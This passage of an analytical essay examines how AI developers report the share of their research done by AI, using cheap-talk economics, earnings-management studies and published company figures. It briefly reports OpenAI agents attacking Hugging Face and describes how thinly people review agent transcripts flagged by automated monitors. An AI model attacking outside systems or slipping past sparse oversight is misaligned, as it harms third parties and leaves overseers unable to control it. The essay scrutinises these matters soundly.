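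Another appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that patents require a human inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, much like laboratory equipment. Under that guidance, the test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A researcher who merely sees that an AI's solution is good may not qualify as an inventor.

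A developer that wants to patent a training method has a reason to emphasize a person's role in inventing it. If it publicly credits the AI instead, someone challenging the patent could quote that statement in court.

Ownership law probably has little effect on headline figures. Courts and patent examiners look at particular works and inventions, not at the share of research that AI does. Developers can also protect much of their code and many of their methods as trade secrets, which need no human author. But the law could bias the underlying records if lawyers encourage researchers to write down their own ideas and nobody encourages them to write down the AI's.

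### "People still decide"

Developers often reassure readers that people keep the important decisions. As Kahn noted, OpenAI wrote in its September report, "People still set our research priorities." It said people also choose between ideas and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

This is probably true. Pistillo and colleagues are deeply worried about how much work developers are handing over, but they agree that developers have handed over decision-making the least. People still set the general direction of research, and senior staff still make the most consequential decisions about whether to go ahead.

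However, the statement identifies who makes a decision but gives very little information about how much judgment goes into it. Imagine a research director who receives 40 proposals from AI agents every Monday, ranked from best to worst, and has enough compute for ten. A director who always approves the top ten is deciding which ideas to pursue, but the company could replace this person with a one-line rule and lose nothing. OpenAI's assurance would be just as true of that director as of one who regularly rejects a top-ranked proposal because it rests on a subtle mistake, which might save months of work.

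The director in this example also depends on the agents for the list of experiments. If the agents never propose a certain kind of experiment, the director may never think to ask for it, and will have full authority to choose, but from a list the agents have already narrowed.

Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of a project in which agents designed every experiment and "[d]irection-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". If the agents would have spent months on a worthless question without that direction, the human contribution was enormous, even though it was their only role. Counting how many decisions remain with people can't show how much they contribute, because one good choice may be worth more than thousands of hours of work.

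People can also only exercise judgment over what they see. Using Anthropic's figures, Pistillo and colleagues report that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People review about 50 of them a week, so they see at most

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%.

This figure covers only a safety check for harmful behavior. Engineers presumably read much more of their own agents' output in ordinary work, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much people review overall. But it shows that people examine little of the agents' activity through that check, even though they make the final decisions.

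OpenAI could make its assurance much more informative by publishing how often human reviewers reject or change what agents propose, how long reviewers spend on each decision, and how often the rejected work would have failed. These figures would still need careful interpretation, because a low rejection rate might mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention or that the agents have become very good. Distinguishing the two would take something like a test with planted errors.

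### When developers volunteer bad news

Developers publish quite a lot that alarms people, and they would publish little of it if these pressures dominated. In the same September report in which it stressed human control, OpenAI volunteered its agent-workday figure and admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full, safe recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI has also made a threshold decision that went against its own interests. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts wondered whether the company had already crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra*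 that the model had crossed the threshold.

This is real evidence against a cynical view, because OpenAI could have kept arguing about the definition. But the attack was public knowledge by then, so a reassuring finding would have been hard to defend. The actual finding also didn't keep Astra off the market, since OpenAI began releasing the model within days, with stronger safeguards.

In November OpenAI rated a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating may have placed no extra burden on OpenAI, although it looks like another burdensome admission. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires High-standard security controls, but OpenAI had also rated the model High for biological and chemical risks, which requires the same controls.

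A Critical rating for self-improvement would be a much harder test of OpenAI's honesty, since it could force the company to stop developing its best models. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how close a model is to that rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the published safety assessment of the model, has separate sections on the tests for Critical biological and cyber capabilities, but its headings for self-improvement mention only tests for the High level and some "additional informational assessments".

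## What happens when both pressures act on the same report?

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed an experiment to test directly whether people still add anything. A developer would give the same AI research tasks to people alone, AI agents alone, and people working with agents. They warned that either result could be awkward to publish. If people with agents did much better than agents alone, the result could undermine the marketing of AI agents. If agents alone did best, the public might worry about unemployment or AI progress that nobody can control.

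A developer with reasons to dislike both results can still bias its report, because it chooses the tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that vague, long-running problems favor teams that include people, while well-defined work that splits into parallel pieces favors agents alone. A developer could choose a mixture that gives an unremarkable result, or not run the experiment at all.

### What free claims can convey

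Much of what a company writes about its own research is easy to write and hard for outsiders to check. Economists call such claims cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants a different outcome.

This example uses invented numbers. A developer knows what share of its research AI does. Investors think every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and they want to guess the true share accurately. The developer wants their guess to be 10 points too high. If investors believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 points to each one. Investors would learn to subtract 10, so the developer would add 20, and soon investors could learn nothing from the figures.

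A vaguer claim can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" for shares below 30% and "high" for shares above it. Investors then guess the middle of the range, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". A developer whose true share is exactly 30% would like investors to guess 40%, which is 25 points from both guesses, so either word suits it equally well. Below 30% it does better with "low", and above 30% it does better with "high", so it has no reason to lie. However, investors learn only which of two wide ranges contains the true share.

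A developer that wanted just 5 extra points could credibly use three ranges, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If it wanted 25 or more extra points, nothing it said would be informative. Sobel and Crawford proved the general result that talk conveys more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. So a vague report is sometimes the most precise one that readers would have reason to believe, rather than an evasion.

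### When a second audience keeps a claim honest

If a developer always wants investors to think it is highly automated and regulators to think people are in charge, each audience, when addressed on its own, should ignore claims the developer could make just as easily if they were false. Yet both might reasonably believe such a claim if the developer makes it to both at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) works out when this happens. In one of its examples, a company wants a high bond rating from rating agencies and low wage demands from its union. Looking profitable helps with the agencies but hurts with the union.

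For example, suppose either AI or people do most of a developer's research. The invented numbers below are the developer's gain or loss when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

| What is true | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| People do most of the research | −1 | +3 | +2 |

The developer would always claim that AI does most of the work if it reported only to investors, and that people do if it reported only to regulators. In public it must tell both the same thing, and it does better by 2 if it tells the truth than if it lies, whether AI or people do most of the work. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

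The developer reports honestly in this example because it gains more from a good impression when it deserves one. Looking highly automated to investors is worth 3 if the developer is highly automated, and only 1 if it isn't. This may be realistic, since investors who believed a false claim will eventually be disappointed. But if investors' enthusiasm and regulators' approval were each worth the same whether the report was true or false, the developer would report honestly only if the two pressures were exactly equal. If investors mattered even slightly more, it would always claim high automation.

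A second audience can also ruin otherwise honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Heads of state may negotiate frankly in private but posture when the public is listening. A developer might likewise tell a government in confidence how far its automation has gone, but publish something uninformative when investors are reading too. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments for several sensitive metrics. This might produce better answers, partly by avoiding subversion, but it could produce worse ones if the developer fears the government more than anyone else.

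Laboratory experiments offer some support for the basic idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that adding a second listener changed what speakers communicated to the first. Speakers also conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication.

However, the two pressures can discipline each other only if both audiences react to the same claim. A real report contains dozens of claims, so each audience can focus on different ones, and the developer can address each audience separately. OpenAI's September report offered investors a striking number of agent-workdays and assured regulators that people still set research priorities. Both statements could be true, but neither made the other more informative.

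### Saying nothing

A developer with two audiences may do best by staying silent. Suppose, in the invented example, that investors already assume AI does most of the research and regulators already assume people do. If the developer says nothing, one audience stays wrong in a way that benefits the developer, and the other is right. Silence is then worth 3 to the developer whether AI or people do most of the research, compared with 2 for public honesty. Farrell and Gibbons compare this to a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other candidate leaves, so the boss may keep both by not revealing the choice.

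But according to a classic argument, silence shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose box holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up, and so on until buyers take silence to mean an empty box.

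A seller who promises at least six apples has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By this reasoning, when Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code, the actual figure was only just above 80%.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar conclusion about salesmen and regulated companies. That conclusion holds if communication is free and the audience can tell when someone is withholding information.

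These conditions mostly don't hold for AI developers. Outsiders often don't know which figures a company has collected, so they can't tell when it is withholding one. If a developer ran the three-team experiment and disliked the result, outsiders might never hear of it. They also can't check a reported automation share themselves, since that would require access to the company's records and agreement on what to count.

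The worst case is also unclear. A suspicious investor would take silence to mean that AI does little, while a suspicious regulator would take it to mean that AI does almost everything. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng about their own research, explains how this uncertainty can keep companies silent. If a cautious company doesn't know what its audience wants, revealing an extreme figure is risky, because some audiences will love it and others will hate it. Companies with extreme figures therefore stay quiet, while companies with middling ones publish. The audience correctly infers that a silent company has an extreme figure, but reacts mildly because it doesn't know which extreme.

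Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. If AI developers follow the same pattern, the public will hear least from a company whose staff have become nearly irrelevant, though it most needs to hear from that company. The comparison is imperfect because a developer knows that both investors and regulators read its reports. But it may not know which will react more strongly, and that uncertainty could have much the same effect.

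Audiences may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had volunteers play a game for 45 rounds, with changing partners and roles. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more when they were accurate, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, so silence should always mean 1.

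Most guessers consistently guessed too high when senders disclosed nothing, and senders generally took advantage by withholding more than the theory predicts. Guessers improved when the experimenters told them how often senders had disclosed each number, but telling them only the average disclosed number didn't help. The game was much simpler than interpreting an AI developer's report, so real readers may well make the same mistake.

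### A report that triggers a penalty

The audiences so far have reacted to what they believe, but under a safety framework the developer's own finding can directly trigger costly safeguards. Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar problem in accounting. When prices are rising, a company can report lower profits, and so pay less tax, by calculating its costs as if it sold its newest and most expensive inventory first. Many American companies were reluctant to switch to this method in the 1970s, which puzzled economists. One explanation is that the companies wanted to show high profits to the stock market. Their reports weren't cheap talk, because the tax bill depended on the reported profit itself.

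False reports also usually have some downside for the company, even without a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying with no downside and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum, and most company reports probably fall somewhere between them.

The next example is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real company. AI does 40% of a developer's research, and the developer reports a share of r percent. Each reported point brings in 10 units through a higher share price and more sales. Inaccuracy has a cost too, because someone may expose it and honest staff may object, and this cost rises with the square of the gap:

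earnings = 10r − ½(r − 40)².

Reporting the true share of 40 earns the developer 400. The best report is 50, which earns 500 − 50 = 450. Above 50, each extra point loses more than it gains. This developer adds 10 points whatever the true share is.

Now suppose each reported point also loses the developer 10 units through public alarm. The pressures cancel, and the developer reports 40. If the loss is only 6 units a point, the developer reports 44. So two pressures that both grow steadily with the reported number offset each other, but they leave an error unless they are equally strong.

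A penalty with a threshold works differently from the cost of alarm. Suppose there is no cost of alarm, but reporting 45 or more triggers a penalty F, such as the cost of new safeguards. By reporting just under 45, the developer earns almost 450 − 12.5 = 437.5, about 12.5 less than it would earn by reporting 50 without the penalty. If F is below 12.5, the developer reports 50 and accepts the penalty. If F is above 12.5, it reports just under 45, which is still nearly 5 points too high. Even a very large penalty won't bring the report down to 40, because the developer avoids all of it by staying just below 45.

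With a true share of 50 and no penalty, the developer would report 60 and earn 550. A report just under 45 again earns about 437.5, which is 112.5 less. The developer therefore overstates automation by 10 points if F is below 112.5 and understates it by about 5 if F is above that. A slightly larger penalty can reverse the direction of the bias even though the developer's research hasn't changed.

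In general, a developer with a true share of t, where t is at least 35, will duck under the threshold if

F > ½(t − 35)².

With F = 200, every developer with a true share between 35 and 55 reports just under 45. If shares in that range are equally common, the average true share is 45, so these reports are almost exactly right on average. But each one could be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction. Without the threshold, every report was exactly 10 points too high, and a reader who knew this could subtract 10 to find the true share. Here, adding the opposing pressure nearly removes the average bias but makes the reports less informative.

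The example assumes that investors take the number at face value. If they learned to subtract 10, exaggerating would no longer fool them, but a developer that stopped exaggerating would suffer, because investors would read its honest 50 as 40. Real thresholds are also vaguer than 45%. Still, the example suggests that outsiders could treat many reports just below a threshold, with none just above it, as a warning sign. With so few leading developers, this pattern might take years to become visible.

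### What companies did with their profits

Economists have studied something similar in company accounts. Reported profit depends partly on accruals, which are adjustments for things like sales customers haven't paid for yet or debts they may never pay. Managers have some freedom in estimating accruals, so unusual ones may indicate that a company is nudging its reported profit up or down.

The US government can protect an industry from imports that are harming it, which gives companies a reason to look unprofitable during an investigation. *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991) estimated what each company's accruals would normally have been, given its economic circumstances. In the year that the US International Trade Commission completed its investigation, the companies' accruals lowered their profits by more than expected.

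Godsell, Welker and Zhang (2017), in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, directly tested the effect of opposed pressures. European companies that sought tariffs on unfairly cheap imports lowered their reported profits, but they did so less when they were raising money from investors or lenders, who prefer high profits. This is good evidence that one pressure can weaken the effect of the other.

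In *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, a QSB Insight interview about the study's preliminary results, Welker said that unexplained accruals raised profits by about 1% of assets in the baseline years and lowered them by about 1% in the years when imports were supposedly causing harm. The effect was stronger in private companies, which have no share price to protect, than in public ones. When governments later reviewed whether a tariff was helping, companies had a reason to show improvement, and the adjustment changed direction. General carelessness or an industry's bad luck can't easily explain that reversal.

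The evidence on companies selling shares is more disputed. *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (Teoh, Welch and Wong, 1998) found unusually high accruals in the year companies went public. Over the next three years, the quarter of companies with the highest accruals earned investors about 20 to 30 percentage points less than the quarter with the lowest. The researchers cautioned that this didn't prove managers had acted intentionally. Their *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings* (1998) linked profit-raising accruals to poor later returns among already-listed companies.

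*When and Why do IPO Firms Manage Earnings?* (Ertimur, Sletten and colleagues, 2017) used quarterly rather than annual accounts and found no sign that companies inflated profits before going public. Profits instead looked inflated around the end of the lockup, typically 180 days after the offering, when early shareholders can first sell. This pattern appeared mainly in companies that faced less scrutiny and whose early shareholders had strong reasons to sell. Earlier studies had suggested that close examination of a prospectus makes companies report more cautiously.

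If automation figures follow the same pattern, readers have at least as much reason to doubt what a developer publishes around the end of its lockup as what it publishes just before listing. Automation figures may also be easier to skew than profits, because auditors check profits against detailed accounting rules, and no comparable rules exist for the share of research that AI does.

### Test scores that sell and test scores that alarm

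AI developers also publish some scores they would like to be high, such as those on general benchmarks, and others they may prefer to be low, such as those on tests of dangerous capabilities. If these motives affected the results, we would expect benchmark scores to be too high and dangerous-capability scores to be too low. The available comparisons cover models from 2025 and earlier, which developers have since replaced, so they are evidence about past behavior.

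Epoch AI checked eight scores that developers had published on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by running the same models itself. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and two were lower. On average, the eight published scores were about 0.7 points higher. None of the differences was statistically significant. If each published score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of eight would be higher about one time in seven.

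This is reassuring about large exaggerations, but the check could not have caught small ones. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, a developer would have had to inflate a score by roughly 4 to 6 points to stand out. Epoch AI also tested only one benchmark and one model per developer, and for Mistral it used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.

Some danger tests from the same period were much further off. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had already got Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on the same part, although Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. After Meta tested one of its models for hacking skills, other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous,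 but its tests hadn't shown that.

The innocent explanation is that testers put in too little effort. To find out what a model can do, they need to give it suitable tools, fix formatting problems and often allow several attempts. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A company determined to hide its model's abilities would be unlikely to have published that correction. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, is multiple choice, so developers and outsiders can easily run it in much the same way. The two kinds of score might therefore have differed in accuracy even if developers had no preference about the results.

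But motives can affect how hard people try. Developers will look for a mistake in the setup when a model does badly on a benchmark that customers watch, but they may accept a low score on a danger test because it is reassuring. Danger scores would then tend to be too low even if everyone was honest. Developers could make this easier to detect by publishing how many staff hours and attempts they put into each kind of test.

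## What have Anthropic and OpenAI reported about their own staff?

Anthropic published its main figures in June and September 2026, and OpenAI did so in September and November. Both companies measured mainly what their AI does, so readers have to work out from those figures how much the staff still matter.

### Lines of code

In its June post, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code in February 2025. Software identifies which merged lines came from Claude, so nobody has to judge who did the work. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the other lines came from automatic code generators, not people.

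The company's leaders had publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. People probably let AI write more of that code, because little depends on a script that someone runs once and throws away. Both numbers may therefore be right. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, used the higher number, although Anthropic had measured the lower one.

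The 90% figure goes back at least to March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, roughly that this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim at the time. The June post suggests that the doubt was justified, at least for merged code. If Claude had already been writing 90% of merged code in autumn 2025, Anthropic would have had little reason to report only "more than 80%" the following May, when its models were much better. By November 2026, Claude's share of merged code had passed 90%, according to an Anthropic launch announcement that Pistillo and colleagues cite.

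Anthropic also reported in June that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

Putting the two June figures together gives an odd result. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines, the other 20% came to

0.2 × 8 = 1.6

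times everything the engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct Claude are unlikely to be typing 60% more code than they did then, and one employee quoted in the post hadn't written any for about five months. A lot of that 20% probably came from code generators, or from Claude without the software noticing. So subtracting the AI's share from 100% doesn't give the human share, even when software does the counting.

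### Claude as the judge

Besides a staff poll, the June figures include several that depend on Claude's judgment. For example, Claude assessed coding sessions and counted one as a success if Claude Code had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Anthropic cautioned that changes in the workload can move these rates in the short term. An assessment of a session presumably also misses any mistake that an engineer discovers a week later.

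Anthropic took more care with a test of research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude each session up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the first Claude or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%.

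For this comparison, Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and said so. The judge also knew that the researcher's idea had led nowhere, while nobody had tried Claude's. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

To check whether the judge favored Claude, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time at bad moments and 20% at good ones would win 42% overall if the two were equally common. It would win less often than that if skilled researchers choose well more often than badly, as they presumably do. The check shows that the judge doesn't always side with Claude, though it can't rule out a slight preference. With this check, the test is one of the few published signs that the researchers'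 judgment was still better than the AI's.

Anthropic acknowledged that people were still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. But it argued that this may not slow progress much, because big new ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. This is a good argument that AI could take over most of the work, but a weaker one that the remaining choices matter little, because somebody has to decide what to scale up, and a bad decision wastes all the work that follows.

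### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

In September, Anthropic switched its measure from lines of code to the AL0–AL5 scale. As of August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) opened with the 26% figure and added that Anthropic would publish the measures regularly. Reuters could just as accurately have written in its headline that people still drive or closely direct 74% of the work.

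IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude then researched how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI is involved, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

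So Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it. The only check on the grades that IT之家 describes is a separate Claude grader, which can catch careless reasoning by the first Claude but not a mistake that both tend to make. For instance, both might read an engineer's message "looks good" as light supervision, when the engineer had spent an hour studying the code before sending it. Anthropic could test for this by asking staff to grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades, and publishing how often their grades matched Claude's. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor metrics like these, with the kind of access its internal risk teams have.

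The choice of records may matter as much as the choice of grader. Slack messages and work records capture only what people and agents do in writing. If a researcher drops a bad idea before writing it down, the records won't show it, so the list probably underrepresents the kind of judgment that people still do best.

The list also dates from July, while the comparison starts in February. If Anthropic applied the July list to February, it left out work that staff had stopped doing by July and included work that they took on only because AI had made it easy.

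The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because a task counts toward the 26% only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised them all to AL4 at once.

In October, Anthropic reported in a study of its own employment that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, as Pistillo and colleagues note. This comes closer than an automation level to measuring the human contribution, because it counts the time when the AI can't continue, or isn't allowed to, until a person responds. But it doesn't show what the person adds either, since an agent can wait just as long for an engineer in a meeting as for one working out a hard problem.

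### OpenAI's agents by the hour and by the dollar

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, there were 5.7.

One big project can move this number a lot. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, by running around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. If every agent ran the whole time, the project took

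10,000 × 88 / 8 = 110,000 agent-workdays.

If a research organization had 2,000 people, they would work about 40,000 days in a month, so this project alone would add 2.75 agent-workdays per human workday to that month's figure. OpenAI may not count such projects, because its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. Still, the example supports Pistillo and colleagues' view that any ratio of AI work to human work will probably be inflated from now on.

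OpenAI's September report also defined the human side of the ratio broadly, using "researcher" for anyone in its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. This could bias the figures in either direction. If managers rarely use agents, including them lowers the average use per person. But when someone on an infrastructure team has an agent repair a broken server, OpenAI counts that as a researcher's task, which could make agents look better at research than they are.

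EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. In mid-August these figures had been a little over $600 and $7,000. The median roughly quadrupled while agent-workdays didn't quite double. OpenAI said that more expensive models and changes in how the models behave could account for some of the rise.

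The largest multiple comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the small pieces of text that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. For OpenAI's legal staff, the multiple was 13. Some of the researchers' growth reflects a low starting point, because they were using coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. The 13-fold increase in tokens also doesn't mean that the legal staff did 13 times as much legal work.

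The OpenAI report also includes more modest evidence that is more informative about the staff. During 2026, researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for stuck researchers. As far as OpenAI knew, the questions hadn't moved to another channel run by people. This comes close to watching a human contribution shrink, because colleagues stopped providing a kind of help and the research carried on without it.

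### The tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, much as Anthropic uses a Claude judge. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. In September it counted only tasks whose actual outcome it could determine, and left out those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped any point on its graph of success rates with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

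Leaving out unclear cases is normal, but here the tasks that remain are probably the ones where human judgment matters least. People can soon tell whether an agent's bug fix works, but if an agent suggests a promising change to how a model learns, its value may stay unclear for months.

The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without human help. This is an improvement, because the September report gave the success rate separately from how often people had stepped in. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's estimates were as follows:

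| Tasks | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August 1 to October 18 |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August 1 to October 18 |

OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison between March and October, so these percentages can't simply extend the September graph. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The last two rows of the table show how much this could matter. Suppose researchers delegated only those two kinds of task, and monitoring made up 20% of them in March. Agents would complete

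0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%

of the tasks alone. If monitoring then grew to half of the tasks, the rate would rise to 52%, although the agents were no better at anything. The true effect could also go the other way. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The 46% is a share of the two-to-four-hour tasks they gave to an agent, so it leaves out any they preferred to do themselves. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. Perhaps people do most of the planning themselves, but the amount of text is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because a decision such as "run the second experiment" takes only four words.

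The press has misread these figures in both directions. Kahn overstated automation by treating agents' running time as research output. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, understated automation by treating the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate, because agents may well have finished many of the remaining tasks after a hint from a person.

### What other developers disclose

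Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure covered all of Google, most of which doesn't do AI research.

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, had found a faster way to do one step in training Gemini, Google's main model, and that this shortened the training by 1%. This figure is much smaller than "90% of code", but it is more informative because it measures an effect on the research instead of the amount of AI activity.

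Pistillo and colleagues complain that developers disclose this information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. The reports developers publish with new models don't make up for this, because they describe one model at its release, not how the company does its research.

### Different documents for different readers

Developers also report on their research in documents written for particular readers, such as customers or investors. If they adjust their statements to suit each audience, what they say should differ between these documents.

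| Document (2026) | Main readers | What the developer reported | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, February | Safety researchers, regulators | Teams may accept code they don't fully understand | Quality of human review |
| Anthropic's risk estimate, April | Safety researchers, regulators | Doubling AI progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it saw | Speed of progress |
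| OpenAI's Codex paper, June | Businesses, economists | The median researcher's AI output grew more than 50-fold | Volume of AI text |
| Anthropic's measurements post, September | Governments, the public | Claude leads 26% of AI R&D | Independence of the AI |
| Anthropic's amended prospectus, November 2 | Investors | It may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration | Speed of progress |
| Anthropic's launch of new Claude models, November | Customers | Claude writes more than 90% of merged code | Share of code |

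Most of these statements can be true together. Claude can write over 90% of the merged code while leading only 26% of the work, because an engineer can direct Claude closely and still have it write the code. But a customer who saw only the launch announcement would probably rate the importance of Anthropic's staff much lower than a reader of the September post would.

The February warning, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, is also consistent with later claims that people supervise and approve the AI's work, because a person can approve a change without understanding it.

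The Codex paper had a more commercial purpose than OpenAI's research reports. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) presented the paper as a measurement of Codex's "economic potential", and the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was among its reviewers. The November report, by contrast, addressed a broader public. Udinmwen's article set the report's 46% figure beside OpenAI's assurance that humans are "still central to AI development". These don't conflict either, since people can be central to work that agents often finish alone.

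Share prospectuses routinely warn investors that the company depends on keeping its key staff. These warnings are weak evidence of how much the staff contribute, and so weak evidence against a claim that AI does most of the work. Lawyers include them to protect against lawsuits, and they would also be true of a company that needed only five people.

Anthropic's April and November statements are harder to reconcile, because both concern a doubling of AI progress. In April the company said this would require a tenfold productivity gain, and in November it told investors that the doubling may soon arrive.

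The rise from under 1% to 26% suggests that Anthropic's models improved a lot in between, but a tenfold increase in the productivity gain would be extraordinary. It is also possible that the April estimate was wrong. If Redwood Research's figure of about 5x is right, Anthropic was already close to the threshold. A change of definition can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's July amendment made the threshold harder to reach.

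The difference in wording may also reflect who the readers were. "Far away" is a comfortable answer in a risk assessment, while "may soon" excites investors and protects the company if it turns out to be true. A biased company would write this, but so might an honest one whose research had unexpectedly sped up. METR's October assessment gives the honest explanation some support. According to Pistillo and colleagues' summary, it found that AI was probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic could make the explanation much easier to judge by repeating its April calculation with November's numbers and publishing both.

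## Can researchers judge how much AI speeds them up?

Software can count the lines of code Claude wrote, but it can't calculate how long a researcher would have taken without Claude, so Anthropic has also asked its staff. If people misjudge this even when they have nothing to gain, a wrong answer from an AI company's employees doesn't prove they were biased.

### Developers who thought they were faster

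METR ran the best-known test in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

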